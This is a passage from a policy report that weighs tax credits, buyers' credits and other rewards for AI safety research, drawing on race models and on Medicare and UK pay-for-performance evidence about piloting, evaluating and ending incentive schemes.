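Arbel thinks the most serious objection to the tax credit is that safety research is hard to tell from capability research, and points to attestation and audits as safeguards. But Arbel calls elaborate schemes to divert the money into capability research "economically irrational", especially given the damage they would do to developers' reputations.

Even if the credit wouldn't pay for extra capability research, companies could claim it by relabeling work they already do. Suppose a company has a $40 million project to make its model follow instructions more reliably, which it needs in order to sell the model. If it can pay lawyers and accountants $1 million to get the project classified as safety research, a 25 percent credit on the full $40 million leaves it $9 million better off, which even a rich company has reason to want.

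A company that describes ordinary product research as safety work might be describing it fairly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety investments are hard to separate from improvements in product quality. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer in some ways and also sells better. Claiming a tax credit for such work wouldn't be fraud, so the company would risk little damage to its reputation, but the public would have paid for research the company was going to do anyway.

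Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* supports OpenAI's request to change how the existing research credit treats rented computing power. The request suggests that a large AI developer finds the details of a tax credit worth its time.

Arbel's two arguments are also in tension, because a credit large enough to change which project a research director chooses is probably large enough to change how the tax department describes the project.

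Relabeling is easier to control among frontier developers than it was in China because there are so few of them. A government could afford to have AI experts review every large claim. It could require developers to get projects approved before they start, as with orphan drugs, and could refuse the incentive for work that a product needs in order to sell. Reviewers could compare each claim with the project's original internal plan. If that plan mentions only customer satisfaction, it would be hard for the developer to present the project later as research on preventing disasters.

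### Buyers' credits and recapture

A credit for buyers depends on whether a product is certified, so it avoids the question of what counts as research, but it could cost far more. Arbel's example is a 10 percent credit on the price of certified AI services. For a developer with $36.5 billion in yearly sales, the credit would cost $3.65 billion a year if every customer could claim it, compared with $30 million for the research credit in the earlier example.

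Arbel models the proposal on the tax break for energy-efficient products, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign what they sold in America. But in a 2017 study of US rebates for efficient appliances, Sébastien Houde and Joseph Aldy found that about 70 percent of the people who claimed a rebate would have bought the efficient appliance anyway, and another 15 to 20 percent had only delayed their purchase by a few weeks. A buyers' credit for AI would be most useful while some leading products were still uncertified, because once they all passed, it would only make AI cheaper.

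Recapture would address the problem that a spending credit pays even if the research achieves nothing. But taking back past credits punishes developers in proportion to the credits they claimed, not the harm they caused. If two developers had identical accidents, one that had received $150 million in safety credits would have to repay it all, while one that had never done any safety research would repay nothing. A developer that expected this might decide not to claim the credit. The extra taxes in the 2025 draft make more sense as a penalty, because they could apply to both developers.

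### Subsidies in a race

The calculations so far treat each developer separately. Economists have also modeled how a subsidy might change a race between developers. These models can show how a subsidy might backfire, but not how likely that is in practice.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies subsidies for computing power, which developers can use for safety or performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the AI race but can make its system harder to keep safe. The effect of a subsidy depends on how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

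In one version of the model, a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are

s = A × √(safety computing) / performance^θ,

where A is a constant, performance grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it, and θ measures how quickly safety gets harder. Suppose a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are 4 to 1, or 80 percent, and cheaper computing leads it to double both kinds of spending. If θ is 0.5, the chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 83 percent. If θ is 2, it falls to 74 percent. In this version, a subsidy for identical competitors improves safety only if θ is below 1.

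Giving the subsidy only to the safer developer can also backfire. Its rival may cut corners to keep up, and the safer developer may be unable to offset the added danger. In some cases it is better to subsidize the less cautious developer, because a lead relieves the pressure that was making it careless. Subsidizing the cautious developer works more reliably if it is far more cautious than its rival and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. A subsidy so large that nobody else can compete also works in the model, but the government would have to pick the winner. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computer under many sets of assumptions but did not prove them in general.

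A credit limited to safety research should do better, because it doesn't make performance cheaper. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that subsidies for safety research worked better than general computing subsidies. Subsidizing developers that met a required level of safety, and penalizing those that didn't, could work much better still. But if developers can claim a safety credit for performance research by relabeling it, the credit becomes a general computing subsidy, with the same risk of making the race more dangerous. Subsidies and penalties based on a required level of safety need an auditor who can tell how safe a developer will be, which is far harder than checking its spending.

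The number of competitors may also matter. In a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, described by UChicago Harris (2026), each company puts a smaller share of its resources into safety as more companies compete. When there are only a few companies, giving them more resources can improve safety. This mildly supports a credit aimed at a handful of frontier developers.

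*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophes. In its setup, one company supplies an AI model to several businesses, which can each do further safety training. The supplier may invest too little because the businesses get part of the benefit. Subsidies increase safety investment only if they go to the right party. Suppose the supplier provides 40 units of safety and each business adds 60 to reach the 100 it wants. If a subsidy leads the supplier to provide 60, each business adds only 40, and the total stays at 100. The government should therefore subsidize the businesses when they are doing their own safety work, and the supplier when they are not.

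More safety research may also do less good than slower capability research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that each start with 5 percent of their computing power in safety research, and assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Raising every developer's safety share to 25 percent lowers that chance to 53.6 percent, while a common limit on the pace of capability research lowers it to 4.1 percent. This is partly because the model assumes diminishing returns, so five times as much computing power for safety produces knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. By the same formula, a tax credit that raised safety computing by a quarter would speed up learning by about 6 percent. The percentages depend heavily on Gan's assumptions, but the comparison is a reason not to treat a research credit as a substitute for limits on speed.

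### The duty to publish

The advocacy group's publication requirement would let other developers use the research that taxpayers help fund. It would also make it harder to relabel other work as safety research, because outside researchers could judge whether the published work relates to safety.

Publication can also speed up rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that finds a dangerous capability in its own system. A public warning helps others defend themselves but also suggests to a competitor that the developer has made progress. If the developer's only reward for a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, the warnings it chooses to publish make everyone safer on balance. If it also receives an outside reward, it may publish warnings that do more to speed up the race than to prevent accidents. Over part of the model's range,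 doubling the developer's total benefit from a warning doubles the number of warnings but quadruples how often the rival speeds up.

Much safety research, such as a better way to detect jailbreaks, reveals less about a developer's progress than a warning of this kind does. When a finding does reveal progress, the government could count a confidential report to the people who can fix the problem as publication. In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel makes rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning.

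## Testing, revising and ending a scheme

A government that offers a prize, safe harbor or tax credit to every AI developer at once will have trouble telling whether it works. Medicare made this mistake with its hospital bonuses but later avoided it with its payments for joint replacements.

### How a pilot became national policy

Congress made hospital pay-for-performance national in March 2010, more than six years after the Premier demonstration began. Most of the favorable evidence was about process scores. In 2007, Glickman and colleagues found no extra fall in heart attack deaths. Jha's much larger study of deaths came out only in 2012, the year the national payments began. Jha told Harvard Magazine that most experts already thought the pilot hadn't really worked, but "there was a sense that we needed to begin somewhere".

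Starting the program everywhere at once made it harder to judge, because few ordinary hospitals were left outside it for comparison. If Medicare had started with half the hospitals, chosen by lottery, and added the rest two years later, researchers would have had a fair comparison for those two years.

### What a lottery revealed

Medicare used a lottery to choose the areas for its joint-replacement experiment, as *Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment Program for Lower Extremity Joint Replacement* (Finkelstein, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes. Medicare sorted 196 metropolitan areas into eight groups by population and past spending, then drew areas at random from each group. The draw put 75 areas under the new payment system and left 121 under the old one.

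Medicare later excluded eight of the 75 areas it had picked because many of their operations already came under another payment scheme. It didn't say which of the 121 comparison areas would have failed the same test, so the researchers analyzed the areas as originally drawn. They chose their main outcome before seeing any results, and left out data from 2015 because hospitals learned during that year which areas had been picked. To look for hidden harm, they checked emergency visits and readmissions, which were not part of the quality score that affected payment.

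In the first year, 33.7 percent of patients in the comparison areas went on to a nursing facility or similar institution, and the share was 2.9 percentage points lower under the new system. Average bills were $453 lower, but the margin of error ran from $909 lower to $3 higher. The quality measures did not clearly change.

Earlier studies of hospitals that had volunteered for similar schemes tended to report large savings. In the lottery, however, the new system changed bills only modestly, and Einav and colleagues found that Medicare at first saved nothing overall.

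Medicare kept the experiment running until December 2024. According to the consultancy Milliman, an evaluation found net savings of $112.7 million in the sixth and seventh years. By then Medicare had changed which hospitals took part and how it set prices, so this is weaker evidence than the results of the original lottery. But Medicare would not have had this evidence if it had ended the experiment after two years. It will make an expanded version compulsory nationwide from January 2028 (CMS, 2026).

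The first-year study covered 131,285 operations, but its precision depended mainly on the number of areas, because Medicare had assigned areas rather than patients. Similarly, if an AI subsidy trial assigned five developers and asked each one's model 10,000 questions, the scores would be precise but the sample would still be only five developers.

### When the payments stopped

The best evidence on ending a scheme comes from the UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework. In *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018) followed 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients from 2010 to 2017. They compared 12 quality indicators whose payments ended in 2014 with six whose payments continued. Performance on all 12 fell within a year, but hardly changed on the other six. Recorded lifestyle advice for patients with high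 blood pressure fell by 62.3 percentage points, thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid by 12.1, and cholesterol control in patients with heart disease by 10.7.

Scotland ended the whole framework in 2016 to reduce paperwork and give doctors more time for patients, but kept collecting data for three years. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 indicators in Scotland with the same ones in England, where payments continued. After one year, 12 had fallen relative to England, and after three, 10 were still lower. The table gives some of the differences in percentage points.

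| Indicator | How it enters the record | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | Staff tick a box | −31.0 | −40.2 |
| Foot check for diabetic patients | Staff tick a box | −13.8 | −22.8 |
| Controlled blood pressure in hypertension | Staff enter the reading | −10.5 | −13.7 |
| Blood sugar below the loosest target in diabetes | Laboratory result arrives automatically | −3.2 | −5.0 |
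| Drugs to prevent clots in heart disease | Mostly automatic, from prescriptions | −0.8 | −1.4 |

The differences in the last row could be due to chance.

Quality held up much better at American veterans' hospitals. In *Sustainability of Quality Improvement Following Removal of Pay-for-Performance Incentives*, Benzer, Young and colleagues studied seven measures at 128 hospitals, where bonuses for those measures ended between 2007 and 2009. Independent reviewers scored a random sample of patient charts from before and after the change. None of the measures fell significantly in the first year without bonuses. Between the last quarter with bonuses and the last quarter studied, five of the seven fell by 2 to 4 points, one did not change and one rose by 3 points.

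Several things could explain the difference from the UK. The veterans' hospitals kept measuring and publishing their scores, most of which were already above 90 percent. The bonuses had gone to hospitals and their managers, who may have changed routines that then lasted without extra effort. But the study had no comparison group, so a general improvement in care could have hidden some of the loss.

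An Australian experiment shows how much a comparison group matters. *The impact of removing financial incentives and/or audit and feedback* (Hocking, Wood and colleagues, 2022) describes clinics where doctors earned 5 to 8 Australian dollars for each chlamydia test of a young patient. The doctors also received a report on their testing every three months and a visit to discuss it. The researchers randomly assigned clinics to lose the payments, the reports and visits, both, or neither, and 55 clinics supplied data.

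Testing fell from 20.2 to 11.7 percent of young patients at clinics that lost the payments, and from 20.6 to 14.3 percent at clinics that kept them. After adjustment, the difference was only 0.9 points, which could be chance. Without the second group, the whole 8.5-point drop could have been mistaken for an effect of losing the money. Losing the reports and visits made a difference of 2.6 points, which suggests that feedback should continue after the money stops. The payments were tiny, so the small effect of ending them doesn't show that ending a large reward would be harmless.

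### Care or paperwork

Both UK studies conclude that some of the decline was in record-keeping rather than care. A doctor can write a blood pressure reading in the notes, where it helps the patient but doesn't count toward the score. A missing tick beside "care plan" doesn't show whether anyone made a plan. In Scotland the falls were largest for work that staff had to record in a particular way, and smallest for prescriptions and laboratory results, most of which enter the record automatically.

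Care probably changed too. A thyroid test appears in the record whenever a laboratory does one, so the 12-point fall in England means fewer patients were tested. The fall doesn't show whether patients' health suffered. Morales and colleagues conclude that ending payments in Scotland probably slightly harmed actual care, and recommend collecting data that depend less on record-keeping, such as how intensively doctors treat high blood pressure.

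An AI funder could face the same uncertainty. If it stops paying developers to publish safety tests and publication falls by half, the developers may still be running the tests privately. To find out, the funder would need to test the models itself or have the right to inspect internal test logs after the payments end.

### What measurement costs

In 2016 Lawrence Casalino and colleagues estimated that US medical practices in four common specialties spent $15.4 billion a year on reporting quality measures. This averaged 785 hours and about $40,000 per doctor each year. Staff spent most of those hours, but doctors spent 2.6 hours a week. The practices estimated their own hours, and the total covers reporting to every insurer, including reporting that had no effect on pay.

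Reporting quality measures is costly for hospitals too. In a 2023 study of Johns Hopkins Hospital, Anirudh Saraswathula and colleagues counted 162 measures, which cost about $5.6 million a year to report. A measure that staff had to collect from patients' charts cost about $34,000, while one that came straight from electronic records cost about $1,900. A hospital with $100 million in Medicare payments could earn $500,000 from a half-percent bonus, and the cost of reporting 15 chart-based measures would use up all of it.

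Automated AI benchmarks are cheap to run, like electronic measures in healthcare, while inspecting a developer's security is expensive, like reviewing patients' charts. A funder should count both its own costs and the developers' when it decides whether to continue a scheme. Otherwise a scheme could look successful because developers' scores improved, even if the testing and paperwork cost more than the improvement was worth.

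### Retiring measures that nearly everyone passes

Medicare leaves process measures out of its national hospital bonus program once they are "topped out", meaning that hospitals at the 75th and 90th percentiles have statistically indistinguishable scores and that scores vary little overall. Paying for such a measure mostly rewards hospitals for what they already do.

But a high score may depend on the payment. The UK evidence suggests that dropping a measure is safer if doctors are still paid for a related one. Morales and colleagues describe an earlier study in which performance on eight indicators held steady for years after they were retired. Seven of them involved checks such as measuring blood pressure. Doctors were still paid for keeping blood pressure under control, and they couldn't show that without measuring it.

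When Medicare drops a measure from its star ratings for private insurance plans, the measure stops counting toward bonuses, but Medicare still monitors it and publishes the results, according to Reid, Kommareddi and colleagues (2021) in *Does Removing Financial Incentives Lead to Declines in Performance?* An AI funder could likewise stop paying for a test once scores are close to the maximum, but keep running a small sample of it. If scores fell, the funder could restore the payment or make the work a legal duty.

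### A pilot for an AI reward

An AI scheme needs a baseline measured before the scheme is announced. A year before the payments began, UK doctors already knew which indicators would earn money, and some scores rose faster than usual during that year. A baseline measured that year would have made the payments look less effective than they were. An AI funder could hire testers to measure current models through ordinary customer accounts before it publishes its plans.

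Past performance is easier to measure in AI than in healthcare, because testers can give a new test to an old model. If the funder tests at least three earlier models from each developer, it can estimate how fast scores were rising before the reward was introduced. The old models must still be available, so the funder should arrange access to them early. The test must also use questions that none of the models saw in training.

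Next, the funder should choose a few outcomes that won't affect payment, and publish its plan for analyzing them. If it pays for resistance to jailbreaks, it might track harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, reported incidents, and jailbreaks in languages that the paid test doesn't cover. Someone other than the developers should collect the data. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that UK doctors' blood pressure readings were lower, and clustered at the target, when the readings counted toward payment.

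The funder will need to replace the test that determines payment regularly, perhaps every six months. For one round, it should run the old and new versions on the same models. If models that score 95 percent on the old version average 80 percent on the new one, the pass mark should drop from 95 to 80, or developers will lose money because the questions got harder. The funder can keep testing for the same type of risk while it changes the questions, which would avoid the yearly changes of target in England's scheme for specialized hospital services.

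When a scheme has an end date, someone has to look at its results. Without one, a government may keep paying after improvement has stopped. Ho and colleagues report that the UK government came to believe it was stuck paying for steady quality rather than improvement, while family doctors saw their practices' income steadily decline after inflation. Connecticut's pilot of AI verifiers has an end date. According to Fathom, a University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. An evaluator could still measure current products before the pilot opens in October 2027, although developers already know it is coming.

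### Learning from five developers

Paying a randomly chosen group of developers can't show much about whether the payments work, because there are too few developers. If a government picks two of five frontier developers at random and pays only them, there are ten possible pairs, so even a useless reward would have a one in ten chance of going to the two that were about to improve most. No ranking of the five by improvement could therefore meet the usual 5 percent standard for ruling out luck.

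Bringing developers in one at a time, in random order, works better. Five developers can join in 120 different orders, so if each improved soon after joining, luck would be an unlikely explanation. But with six months between entries, the last developer would wait two years. In that time, its competitors would collect the reward, and it might copy their methods.

Paying for randomly chosen risks gives many more comparisons. Suppose the funder lists 20 risks, such as help with cyberattacks or leaks of private data, and draws a different ten for each of the five developers. The developers know which ten will earn money. This gives 50 paid combinations of developer and risk and 50 unpaid ones. If score changes vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the combinations are independent, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of

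10 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2 points.

An effect of 6 points would usually be detectable. But the combinations would not be fully independent, because a new training method may affect many risks at once, so the real margin of error would be wider.

The comparison can also overstate the benefit if payment draws staff away from the unpaid risks. Suppose the paid risks improve by 6 points and the unpaid ones worsen by 2, compared with their earlier trends. The gap is 8 points, but the average gain across all 20 risks is 2. If work on the paid risks also helps with the unpaid ones, the gap will understate the benefit. The evaluator should therefore report each group's change from its own trend as well as the gap.

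Assigning individual models by lottery is a good way to test rewards for work done separately on each release, such as giving outside testers a month of access. Five developers that each release three models a year would provide 15 models to assign. The approach would not work well for rewarding new safety methods, because a developer would use them in all its models, including those not assigned the reward.

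A government can test verifiers with even fewer developers. It could send each of the 15 models to two verifiers chosen at random and see which verifiers pass models that others fail. It could add a few models with planted flaws to find out whether the lenient verifiers are missing real problems. It could also test whether verifiers are stricter when they are paid by a central fund instead of by the developer.

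None of these designs can show that a reward prevents rare catastrophes, only whether it changes test results, precautions or verifiers' decisions.

### Deciding when to stop

The funder should set a stopping rule before it has results to defend. Suppose it decides that the scheme is worth its cost only if it improves resistance to jailbreaks by at least 5 points. After two years, it could act on the estimate like this:

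| Estimated effect | Margin of error | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −1 to 4 | Stop, because even the top of the range is below 5 |
| 7 points | 3 to 11 | Continue until the next review |
| 4 points | −2 to 10 | Extend once, for one year, then stop unless the evidence improves |

The funder should also fix the dates of its reviews in advance. If a useless scheme has a 5 percent chance of looking effective at any single review, its chance of looking effective at least once in five reviews of the accumulating data is about 14 percent. However, the funder should be able to suspend payments at any time if there is evidence of serious harm or cheating.

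A funder can also learn from ending the scheme. Bruce Guthrie, who worked on both UK studies, suggests in a 2018 interview, *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn?*, that payers withdraw incentives at random. An AI funder could choose half of the risks by lottery and stop paying for scores on them, while still testing all of the risks. If scores for that half did not fall for a year, it could end the other payments too. It would have to rule out bringing back the same reward, because a developer that expected the reward to return could let its scores fall on purpose.
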